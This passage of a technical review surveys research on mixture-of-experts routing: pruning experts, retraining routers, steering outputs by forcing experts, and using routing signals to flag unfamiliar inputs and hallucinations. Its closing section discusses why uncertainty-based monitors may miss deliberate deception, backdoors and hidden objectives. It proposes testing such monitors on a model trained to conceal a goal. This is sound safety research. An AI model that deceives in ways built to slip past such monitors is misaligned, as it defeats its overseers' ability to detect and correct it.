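If the statistic predicts importance, the difference should be positive on average. They report this average as Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more on 58% of tokens.

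The team ran 60 tests, one for each combination of four statistics, five layers and three models. Because each model had 20 tests, the team required a p-value below 0.0025 on a t-test and a consistent result on a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 met this standard, and every effect size (d) was below 0.23.

As a control, they ranked the selected experts by their routing weight on the token instead of by an average over the whole text. This gave one positive result in 15 tests, in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). They argue that this result shows the audit could detect a real effect.

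That argument is weaker than it looks. The positive result has a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for the control. The largest of the 60 other results, for output variation in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, has a d of 0.222. Like the positive result, it passed the t-test, but the team dismissed it because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. Applying the Wilcoxon test strictly would reject both results. With 200 tokens, a result needs a d of about 0.22 to pass the t-test, so a true effect of 0.15 would pass only about one time in six.

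The individual results suggest weak effects for some statistics. The table combines the 15 results for each one.

| Statistic used to rank the experts | Positive results out of 15 | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| How often the expert runs | 10 | 0.03 |
| Average routing weight when selected | 8 | 0.01 |
| Average output size | 14 | 0.06 |
| Variation in output | 12 | 0.06 |
| Routing weight on the token itself | 13 | 0.08 |

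If a statistic had no predictive value, about half its results would be positive. The 15 results may not be independent, so these counts are only suggestive. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent. That description fits the first two statistics better than the two based on outputs. Even so, with a d of 0.06, someone using the statistic would pick the more important expert on about 52% of tokens, which is of little practical use.

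The audit also compares only experts that the router has selected for a token, whereas pruning removes an expert for every token. Suppose expert A runs on 200,000 of a million tokens and expert B on 20,000, and removing either adds 0.01 to the loss on each token where it runs. The audit would find no difference between them, but removing A would increase the total loss ten times as much. Engmann and colleagues accept that they haven't shown pruning by usage fails. They conclude only that when it works, it does not work by finding the experts that matter most to individual tokens.

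### Removing seven of eight selected experts

They suggest that redundancy explains why pruning can still succeed. In OLMoE, they removed up to seven of a token's eight selected experts in one layer at a time, starting with the expert with the highest routing weight. The table gives the average increase in loss over 500 positions, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Layer | One expert removed | Seven experts removed |
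|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.431 |

An increase in loss of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%, and an increase of 0.431 nats lowers it by about 35%. A few tokens account for most of the increase. The median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer, but the 95th percentile in the last layer was 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about 7% of its former value.

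Engmann and colleagues infer that almost any choice of experts to prune in the early and middle layers is harmless, so almost any rule for choosing them will look harmless there. But they removed experts from only one layer at a time. Removing seven experts from one of the five earlier layers raised the loss by an average of 0.054 nats. If pruning each layer before the last added the same amount, the loss would rise by about 0.8 nats in total, enough to more than double perplexity.

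### A few experts that the whole model needs

Some experts are not redundant. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on three of its 6,144 experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Without them, its average score on five reasoning tests fell from 69.4 to 4.0, and on mathematics problems it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Removing three random experts from the same layers lowered the average only to 69.0. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten such "super experts" lowered the average from 75.6 to 1.8.

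These experts matter most on the first token of a text. The router gives them very high scores there, and they output extreme values that stay in the token's hidden state through the later layers. In those layers, the first token then acts as an attention sink, which means it receives a large share of attention whatever the text is about. When Su and colleagues removed the three experts from Qwen3, attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers.

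This role would barely show up in a usage count. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token adds at most 0.1 percentage points to an expert's selection rate, whereas the average expert in Qwen3 runs on 6.25% of tokens. Su and colleagues found the super experts by looking for extreme output values. Engmann and colleagues' audit could also miss them, because it measures only the prediction at the position where the expert is missing, and a super expert's output on the first token affects every later prediction.

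Other experts may become necessary only in certain contexts. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov et al., 2026) adapted two mixture-of-experts models to a classification task by optimising the prompt or adding learned vectors to the context. Pruning experts showed that the adapted models depended on some rarely used ones. Load statistics alone did not reveal this dependence.

### Comparing pruning scores

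If redundancy made all pruning rules about equally good, it would hardly matter which statistic engineers used. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, found that it mattered a great deal when they deleted a quarter of the experts from every layer without retraining. They write most of the common rules as versions of one formula:

score of expert i = (1 / nᵢᵇ) Σ gᵢᵅ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ᵝ, summing over the nᵢ tokens routed to expert i

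Here gᵢ is the routing weight and ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. If b, α and β are all 0, the score is the number of tokens the expert receives. Setting only β to 1 gives the total length of its output vectors, and setting both b and β to 1 gives their average length.

For example, suppose expert A runs on 1,000 tokens with an average output length of 1, and expert B runs on 100 tokens with an average output length of 5. Expert A ranks higher by usage (1,000 against 100) and total output length (1,000 against 500), but expert B ranks higher by average output length (5 against 1).

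The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quarter of its experts removed. Liu and colleagues calculated the scores on C4, a collection of general web text. The last column averages six groups of tests, including the three shown.

| Experts ranked by | Coding (EvalPlus) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts removed | 87.1 | 80.2 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
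| Usage | 0.0 | 19.6 | 73.2 | 41.1 |
| Total output size | 0.1 | 19.4 | 73.5 | 41.1 |
| Average output size × routing weight | 59.9 | 77.8 | 72.1 | 61.9 |
| Average output size | 86.8 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 70.7 |

Pruning experts by their usage on web text destroyed the model's coding ability but left its multiple-choice score almost unchanged. Measuring usage on code instead, with the same pruning rule and the same number of deleted experts, gave a coding score of 86.2, so the difference must come from the text. Usage therefore helps predict the effect of removing experts, but only on text similar to the sample used to measure it.

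This is also some of the best evidence that experts differ by subject, because deleting experts that are idle on web text removed one ability but not others. However, a score of exactly zero might partly reflect a failure to write code in the required format.

Usage becomes a less reliable guide to which experts to delete as more are deleted. When half of Qwen3's experts were deleted using rankings calculated on code, its coding score was 70.0 with experts ranked by usage and 85.0 with experts ranked by average output size. Ranking by a combination of usage, routing weight and output size gave 85.5. Liu and colleagues recommend average output size for a general-purpose model, and adding usage and routing weight when the intended task is known.

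Two other comparisons suggest that usage is informative but rarely the best guide to which experts to remove. *PRIME* (2026) describes a method that deletes some experts and merges others. When the method ignored usage, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average multiple-choice score fell from 70.5 to 66.8 at one compression setting. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026), choosing which 10% of experts to delete by their usage gave an average score of 46.6, while four other rules gave scores between 47.7 and 49.0.

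These results count against the claim that redundancy makes the rules interchangeable, at least when every layer loses a quarter of its experts. OLMoE's average score fell from 39.6 to 18.6 when experts were removed by the best rule and to 12.4 when they were removed by usage. However, Engmann and colleagues could remove nearly all of a token's selected experts in one of OLMoE's earlier layers with little effect. In both studies, output size predicted importance better than usage did.

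### Alternative routes for the same token

Yoon and colleagues replaced the router's whole set of experts for a token, rather than removing a single expert. They used correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard competition mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the standard route of eight experts through the last layer with 32 alternative routes of the same size. They sampled the alternatives by adding random noise to the router's scores for the 32 highest-scoring experts. They rated each route by the probability that the model then gave to the token it had actually written next.

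The choice of route made little difference for most tokens. For 79% of tokens, the alternative routes gave the next token an average probability above 90%, and the best route was only 0.2 percentage points better than the standard one. Yoon and colleagues call a token fragile if this average is 50% or less, which applied to 6.9% of tokens. For these, the standard route gave the next token an average probability of 40.2%, and the best route gave it 60.6%.

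The best of 33 routes would look better than the standard one even if the router could not have chosen better. Suppose all the routes were equally good on average, and their probabilities for a given token varied around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 33 would average about 61%, close to the reported figure. Finding that route also requires the next token, which is not available to the router.

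The standard route's rank among the 33 is more informative. A random ranking would place it first 3.0% of the time, in the top five 15.2% and in the top ten 30.3%. The table gives the actual rates on fragile tokens in the last layer of four models.

| Model | First | Top five | Top ten | Gap to the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.8% | 10.5% | 36.7% | 20.4 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8% | 23.7% | 44.8% | 11.8 points |
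| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.6% | 5.1% | 26.2% | 24.9 points |
| OLMoE | 6.4% | 27.8% | 59.0% | 20.8 points |
| Random rank | 3.0% | 15.2% | 30.3% | – |

In Qwen3, the standard route ranks first less often than chance would predict, but ranks in the top ten more often. One might expect this of a middling route, because the alternatives are random variations on it, and some will usually be much better and others much worse. Yoon and colleagues also report that the standard route's probability stays close to the alternatives' average. The router therefore seems to have little useful information about which of these similar routes is best for a fragile token, but it doesn't choose unusually bad ones.

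OLMoE's router does clearly better than chance. Engmann and colleagues also found their one positive result for per-token routing weights in OLMoE's last layer. Together, these results make it more plausible that the router's preferences in that layer are meaningful.

A fragile token can also have several good continuations. If "so" and "therefore" would both fit and the model happened to write "so", a route that favours "so" scores higher without improving the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the written token was a lucky sample.

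### Retraining only the router

Retraining the router should help if better routes exist and the router can learn to find them. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, using about 2,300 correct solutions for Qwen3 and 2,200 for gpt-oss-20b. At each difficult token, they sampled alternative routes. If the best alternative was better than the router's current choice, they trained the router to prefer it.

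They then tested both models on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each. The retrained models scored slightly higher on pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, for most values of K. Yoon and colleagues present the gains as a minimal demonstration that the router can be trained to choose better routes, not as a practical method. Their error bars cover the randomness of the attempts but not the choice of problems, so the gains might not carry over to another competition. The comparison also lacks a control in which the router trains on the same solutions with randomly chosen preferences.

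On the original Qwen3 solutions, the retrained router chose the best route 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, but the gap on fragile tokens widened from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The comparison is imperfect because the new router also changes which alternatives the team samples and which tokens count as fragile. Still, if most of the gap comes from picking the best of many routes with hindsight, much of it would remain even with a better router.

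### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens through chosen experts in many layers at once. To choose the experts for a concept, they ran example words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer. They then added 8 to that expert's router score while the model processed other text. This almost always gets the expert selected, and the router still picks the other seven. The experiment tests whether an expert's use on one kind of text predicts what it does on another.

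Athmaram and colleagues began with the colon, which Ye and colleagues had found takes different paths in code and in clock times. In Python, a colon can introduce a data type, as in "total: int". When Athmaram's team forced such colons and the tokens after them onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39, digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the characters the model wrote. Boosting a random path by the same amount gave 1.8%. The team describes the 79.2% share as 44 times the random-path result, but it is only nine times the normal level. The model also wrote strings such as "188108824081" more often than recognisable times, so the path seems to promote digits in general.

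Forcing a path for religion had a smaller effect. The team built the path from Chinese words and tested it on 60 neutral English prompts, so the model could not repeat the example words. The probability of English religious words rose only from 0.12% under a random path to 0.83%, although this was a 7.1-fold increase, and the generated text barely changed. Of nine concepts, only religion and money showed a strong response.

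Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits reinforce themselves, because a digit in the text makes another digit more likely. Forcing only the first token raised digits to 21% of the output, and forcing the first four raised them to 60%. They suspect that religious words don't reinforce themselves, but did not test this directly.

The effect of forcing an expert depended on which expert was forced and on its routing weight. Religious words were 3.7 times as likely under the religion path as under a path of equally busy experts, and 6.6 times as likely as under a path matched for output size, so neither load nor output size can predict which words an expert will promote. The boost used to force an expert gives it a routing weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that naturally ranks first. Since the weights add up to one, the other seven experts share only about 0.04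 and contribute almost nothing, which may help explain why even a random path changes the output.

At a more natural weight, the religion path still raised the probability of religious words to about 3.5 times its normal level. On a second list of words, which had not been used to choose the path, the increase was not statistically significant. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, the effect disappeared.

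Results in other models were weaker. The religion path raised religious words to 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times in OLMoE, but lowered them to 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The clock-time path had no effect in OLMoE until the team kept the total routing weight at its normal level, and even then only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

### Removing one expert or several

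To test whether the model needs these experts, Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert on the path when the router had selected it naturally. They compared this with removing another selected expert whose output was about the same size. For religion, removing the path's expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing the other expert did, with a confidence interval from a 0.43-point drop to a 0.24-point rise. The test for clock times could show little, because the model already gave the expected tokens a probability of 99.98%.

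Single experts mattered more in the small models studied in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Ternovtsii and Bilak gave a model the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and removed the expert with the highest routing weight in one layer. The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. They also blocked one expert for each of four categories of word. Blocking the place-name expert had the effect described earlier, and blocking the time expert made words about time 34% less likely. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" hardly changed the probability of those words, but these experts seldom ran on the test prompts, so blocking them could have little effect.

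For comparison, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked random experts and found no effect. But each layer selects only 12 of its 1,024 experts per token, so a random expert would be inactive about 99% of the time. Blocking a different active expert would be a fairer control. The experts are also unusual because each reads only one direction in the hidden state and writes only one, so they probably overlap less than typical experts.

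In larger models, removing several experts together can have a selective effect. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identifies sets of experts tied to single facts, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Deactivating these sets disrupted answers far more often than deactivating the same number of random experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, deactivating them left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, so it could still answer most of the questions in at least one language.

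A model may also depend on units smaller than an expert. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons most important for a subject are spread over many experts. When they pruned a quarter of the neurons in six models, choosing them across all experts, the models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. In GLM-4.7-Flash, pruning neurons gave an average score 2.9 points higher than a leading method that prunes whole experts.

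### Why the results differ

Forcing an expert can change the output even when removing it does not, because removal tests only whether the model needs that expert. Suppose either of two experts is enough to make "prayer" a likely next word. Removing one would change nothing, because the other would still make the word likely, but forcing either onto a neutral sentence could make "prayer" more likely. The successful forcing and inconclusive removal in Athmaram and colleagues' experiments are therefore compatible.

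The number of experts removed also matters. A model can often compensate for one missing expert at one token, but it may fail when engineers delete a quarter of the experts in every layer. Chen and colleagues also removed many experts at once when they masked language-specific experts, which sharply reduced accuracy in Swahili. Super experts are an exception because so much of the later computation depends on a single token.

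A routing statistic averaged over web text can't show what an expert contributes to a particular line of code. A per-token routing weight is more specific, but it predicts the size of an expert's contribution better than how much that contribution matters to the model's prediction. In Qwen1.5-MoE, Engmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 to 0.74 between an expert's routing weight and how far removing the expert moved the hidden state. The correlation between that movement and the expert's effect on the model's final scores was only 0.08 to 0.39. Much of the predictive value is lost between the layer's output and the prediction, where later layers can offset the change or be unaffected by it.

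### Testing whole paths and larger models

Athmaram and colleagues say the next step is to remove whole paths. To test the religion path, researchers could take text that is naturally about religion and block the path's expert in each middle layer whenever the router selects it. As controls, they would block other paths that are used equally often on that text and have outputs of the same size. If religious words became much less likely only when the whole religion path was blocked, redundancy between layers would explain why removing one expert did so little. If blocking the religion path made those words no less likely than blocking the control paths did, the religion path would be able to push the model towards the topic without being necessary for it.

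To test the statistics directly, researchers could first rank experts by usage, routing weight and output size, then delete them from the whole model and measure the damage on new texts. Only half of these texts would resemble the sample used for the ranking. Deleting the same number of experts at random would show how much of the damage redundancy alone explains. The token-level audit would also need about 3,500 tokens per test, instead of 200, to detect an effect of d = 0.065 four times out of five at Engmann and colleagues' threshold.

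Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The exceptions include two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 in the tests of super experts and GLM-4.5-Air in the tests of single facts. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts per token, so removing one might matter less because 15 others still run. But with more experts, each could have a narrower role that no other expert can fill. Repeating the deletions on models of that size would show which effect is stronger.

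## Whether routing signals can warn of unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A routing log that can't show which experts matter could still be useful if it helped identify unreliable answers. Language models often answer fluently even when they don't know the correct answer. If the router gives many experts nearly equal probabilities, perhaps no expert suits the input, and users should trust the answer less.

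### Why an even spread might indicate unfamiliar text

Wang and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this. Training aligns the router with the directions in which ordinary text varies. If unfamiliar text produces hidden states that lie mostly in other directions, every expert's score will be close to zero, so the softmax will give all the experts similar probabilities.

The toy router that ignores the third number of the hidden state gives (1, 2, 0) scores of 2, 0.9, 1 and −1, and the highest probability is 0.57. For (0.1, 0.2, 5), the scores are a tenth as large, and the highest probability is 0.28, close to the 0.25 of an equal split.

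A test of this idea compared 16 web texts with versions whose tokens were shuffled or reversed. The router's highest probability, a common measure of confidence, was lower for the altered texts. This fits the idea, but the sample is small and the changes are extreme, so it is weak evidence that routers react to subtler problems, such as a question about a recent event. Scrambled text is also easy to detect without the router, because the model predicts it badly.

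### Why the signal can fail

Router probabilities are not trained to measure uncertainty. The training loss compares the model's output probabilities with the token that came next, so overconfident predictions raise the loss. There is no correct choice of expert to compare router probabilities with in the same way. They select experts and weight their outputs, and training favours whatever values improve the prediction. Yoon and colleagues, for example, used output probabilities rather than routing entropy to find the tokens on which a better route might have helped.

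A strong load-balancing penalty can also produce high entropy on familiar text, because the router can satisfy a Switch-type penalty by giving every expert the same probability for every token.

An even spread may also mean that several experts would do equally well. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) argues that high entropy makes the selection sensitive to small changes, but this does not always hold when a layer selects several experts. Suppose a layer selects 8 of 64 experts, and the router gives eight of them 12.5% each and the rest nothing. The entropy is 3 bits, although the selection is clear. If the router instead gives one expert 90% and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other 63, the entropy is 1.07 bits, although seven of the eight selections are arbitrary. The margin between selected and unselected scores would distinguish these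 cases, but researchers have mostly tested entropy.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

The usual measure of a warning signal is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar questions have entropies of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 bits and two unfamiliar ones have 1.5 and 2.0. The unfamiliar question has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar questions tend to get lower scores than familiar ones.

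In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Imperial College London), Li (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter IBM Granite model on elementary science questions. Li then measured how well various signals separated these questions from 500 questions in each of four other sets, two on school science and the others on medicine and law.

Li also replaced some of the model's routers with Bayesian ones, which treat the scores as uncertain. In the most successful version, a small network reads the hidden state and predicts a correction Δ to the ordinary scores and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the scores vary and how they vary together. The model draws many sets of scores from

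s ~ Normal(Wx + Δ, Σ)

It converts each set to probabilities, averages them and selects the experts with the highest averages. The warning signal, called logit variance, is the sum of the variances on the diagonal of Σ.

Training minimises

loss = prediction loss + β × KL(Normal(Δ, Σ) ‖ Normal(0, I))

The second term pulls every variance towards 1. If noise in a single score raises the prediction loss by ½cσ², the total loss is lowest when σ² = β/(β + c). The variance is therefore small where noise would greatly increase the prediction loss and close to 1 where it would have little effect. This objective doesn't train the network to detect unfamiliar text, and a high variance could mean only that the experts are interchangeable, so experiments are needed to show whether it works as a warning.

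| Signal (AUROC) | School science, easy | School science, hard | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router: selection entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Ordinary router: output entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 |
| Bayesian router: logit variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Bayesian router: output entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 |

Output entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. With the ordinary router, output entropy performed as well as selection entropy on the easy science questions and better on the other three sets.

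Logit variance did much better on medicine and law. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the familiar questions would catch about 27% of the medical ones at an AUROC of 0.679 and 56% at 0.844. But the Bayesian router also improved detection by output entropy, which scored slightly higher than logit variance on all four sets. Those differences are no larger than sampling error, so on this evidence someone using the Bayesian router could monitor only the output.

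The Bayesian router also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When Li trained and tested the model on medical questions, the average gap between the two fell from 0.183 to 0.022, but accuracy dropped from 55.0% to 49.4%.

Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, extended the work to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE. Averaged over the same four question sets, logit variance had an AUROC of 0.773 in Qwen and 0.733 in DeepSeek, compared with 0.677 and 0.637 for the ordinary router's entropy. They conclude that variance is better than "standard predictive entropy", but their results table compares it only with routing entropy. In the thesis's Granite results, output entropy did better than logit variance.

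The second design learns a temperature for each token and divides the router's scores by it before the softmax. In Granite, the temperature alone was barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.509. The entropy of the rescaled probabilities reached 0.743, almost the same as logit variance. Plain entropy can therefore become a better signal if developers train the router differently.

All these tests check for questions from a different collection, not for wrong answers. The vocabulary of medical and elementary science questions also differs so much that simple counts of each word could probably separate them.

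### Detecting false statements

In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) study hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. They distinguish uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty that arises because many continuations are reasonable, as after "The weather is". A useful warning should respond to missing knowledge, and they hope that disagreement between experts reflects it, as earlier work on image models suggested.

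The InnerExpert detector calculates eight kinds of signal for every token of an answer. The term uᵢ is expert i's share of a layer's routing weight since the answer began.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Router entropy | How evenly the router spreads its probability for this token |
| Expert hidden score | How varied the selected experts' outputs have been |
| Expert similarity | How alike the selected experts' outputs are for this token |
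| Expert usage | The shares uᵢ themselves |
| Gini impurity | 1 − Σuᵢ² |
| Effective number of experts | 1 / Σuᵢ² |
| Hidden-state score | How varied the hidden states have been |
| Attention score | How strongly each token attends to itself |

The last two are available in any transformer. A classifier uses the signals to score each token, and the answer's score is the highest of its token scores. The team tried five types of classifier.

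The experiments used OLMoE and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. For the training data, each model answered 2,318 questions about news from 2024 and 2025, once with supporting evidence in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the evidence and marked any unsupported words. The tests used news questions from the first half of 2026 and four other question sets. The table gives the average AUROC for whole answers.

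| Signal or detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Expert hidden score | 0.693 | 0.722 |
| Expert entropy | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Output entropy | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert, best classifier | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Router entropy was barely better than guessing in OLMoE. In Gemma, hallucinated answers tended to have lower router entropy, so treating high entropy as a warning would have done worse than chance. Expert entropy, apparently the entropy of the usage shares, was the best single signal in Gemma but weak in OLMoE.

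Some of these figures also depend on how the team combined values across layers and tokens. For a single token and layer, Gini impurity and the effective number of experts always rank cases in the same order, because both depend only on Σuᵢ². But their AUROCs in OLMoE were 0.599 and 0.685.

InnerExpert located hallucinated words less accurately than it classified whole answers. The same classifier had a token-level AUROC of 0.736 in OLMoE and 0.753 in Gemma, compared with 0.639 and 0.541 for output entropy.

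### What the detector may have learned

Whether the prompt contains evidence predicts the labels well. In the training data, GLM-5.1 marked 85.4% of the answers Gemma wrote without evidence as hallucinated, but only 13.3% of those it wrote with evidence. A rule that flagged every answer written without evidence would have an AUROC of 0.86 on Gemma's training data and 0.80 on OLMoE's. InnerExpert's scores on the test sets are not much higher, and the published results pool answers written with and without evidence. InnerExpert could therefore be succeeding partly by detecting whether the model had evidence to copy from.

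Answer length may contribute too. Gemma often replied with just a name or number when it had evidence, but tended to write a sentence when it didn't. A one-token answer can use at most eight routed experts per layer, and each further token can add others, so the effective number of experts tends to rise with length. Fonseca and colleagues don't report how well length alone would perform.

The labels also reflect whether the evidence supports an answer more than whether the answer is true. Asked which director won an award, Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but GLM-5.1 marked this as a hallucination because the evidence referred to her only as "the 'Barbie' director". A human annotator agreed with the labels on 173 of 200 answers.

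The most relevant baseline is HaluNet, a neural detector that combines hidden states with output probabilities and entropy. The team rebuilt it from its published description and trained it on the same labels as InnerExpert. InnerExpert scored 0.031 higher than HaluNet in OLMoE and 0.011 higher in Gemma, where only one of its five classifiers beat HaluNet. Three of OLMoE's five test sets each contained only 19 to 22 supported answers out of 400, so a few answers could change its scores noticeably. HaluNet added only about 10% to generation time, while InnerExpert made generation take 2.5 to 3 times as long, mainly because of the work of extracting the signals.

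InnerExpert also includes hidden-state and attention scores, and the team did not test it without the expert signals, so we can't tell how much those signals add.

A practical alarm also needs a threshold that works on new data. The InnerExpert classifier with the best AUROC in Gemma had an average F1 score of 0.553 for whole answers, compared with 0.849 for another InnerExpert classifier. Its score was low because the threshold chosen on the training data did not suit the test sets.

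### What routing adds to the hidden state

Because the router is linear, any linear probe of its scores is also a linear probe of the hidden state. If v contains the probe's weights, then

v · (Wx) = (Wᵀv) · x

A hidden-state probe with weights Wᵀv would give exactly the same answer as a probe on the router's scores with weights v. A hidden-state probe can also detect warning signals that are absent from the scores, because most directions in the hidden state don't affect the scores.

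In practice, a probe learns from limited data and may do better with fewer inputs. Du, Rossi and Hu made the most direct comparison in *RouteVerify* (2026). They used 290 pairs of worked solutions. In each pair, one solution was correct up to a given step and the other had its first error at that step. They asked mixture-of-experts models to judge the step, then trained linear probes on the activations at the step's last token. The table gives the range over eight models.

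| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the router | 0.84–0.92 |
| Hidden state after the layer | 0.83–0.91 |
| Router scores | 0.80–0.88 |
| Weights of the selected experts | 0.69–0.79 |
| Words of the step | 0.74 |

Router scores therefore contain more information about errors than the words alone, but slightly less than the hidden state. Recording only the selected experts' weights, as in many logs, loses much of this information.

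Du and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They replaced the router scores for one solution with scores recorded on another and measured the change in the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct". Replacing the scores in every layer shifted the verdict in all nine models, but in eight of them the effect did not reliably depend on whether the scores came from a correct or an erroneous solution. When they instead replaced the hidden state after a single layer, the effect did reliably depend on this in eight models. A monitor can still use a signal that the model does not rely on, but later training might remove the signal without changing the model's behaviour.

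In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) found a similar relationship when predicting reasoning roles. They labelled parts of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning with six roles, such as planning, recalling a fact or checking earlier work, and trained probes to predict the role at each token. A probe on the 128 router scores of one layer had an average F1 score of 0.608, compared with 0.658 for a probe on 2,048 hidden-state values. Combining the router scores of nine layers, 1,152 numbers in total, raised the average F1 to 0.659. A probe on hidden states from the same nine layers, compressed to the same size, scored 0.657.

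Routing data can therefore be a compact substitute for the hidden state. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, storing the hidden state at each layer would take 16 times as much space as storing every router score. The smaller size helps a developer who wants to keep records and decide later what to look for, but it matters less for a monitor that runs alongside the model, because it can read the hidden state and discard it.

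The linear argument does not apply to the experts' outputs. Experts transform the hidden state nonlinearly, so a simple probe on the hidden state could have trouble detecting disagreement between them. This is the best reason to pursue InnerExpert's approach, but it concerns what experts compute more than which experts the router selects.

### Deception and hidden objectives

The hardest cases for safety monitoring are models that mislead their users or pursue goals their developers did not intend. No published experiment appears to show that routing signals reveal either behaviour. Li and Wicker caution that their method does not by itself prevent backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

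Measures of uncertainty are also poorly suited to detecting deliberate deception, because a deceptive statement need not involve unfamiliar text or missing knowledge. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in detectors like theirs, which assign low uncertainty to errors copied faithfully from the training data or the prompt. A probe trained on known examples of deception might detect it from the router scores, but the hidden state would contain the same information.

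### The comparison that would decide

To test whether routing adds anything, researchers could train the same kind of classifier on four sets of inputs taken from the same answers: output probabilities, hidden states, router scores, and hidden states combined with router scores. A fifth version would add the experts' outputs. Researchers should label each answer by whether it is true and report results separately for prompts with and without evidence. They would fix each classifier's threshold in advance, for example to flag 1% of correct answers, and then test it on questions about new subjects.

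Researchers should also vary the number of labelled examples, since the compact router scores are most likely to help when examples are scarce. If adding the scores to the hidden states caught no more errors even then, their remaining advantage would be that they take less space to store. Running the same comparison on a model deliberately trained to conceal a known objective would provide the first direct evidence on deception.
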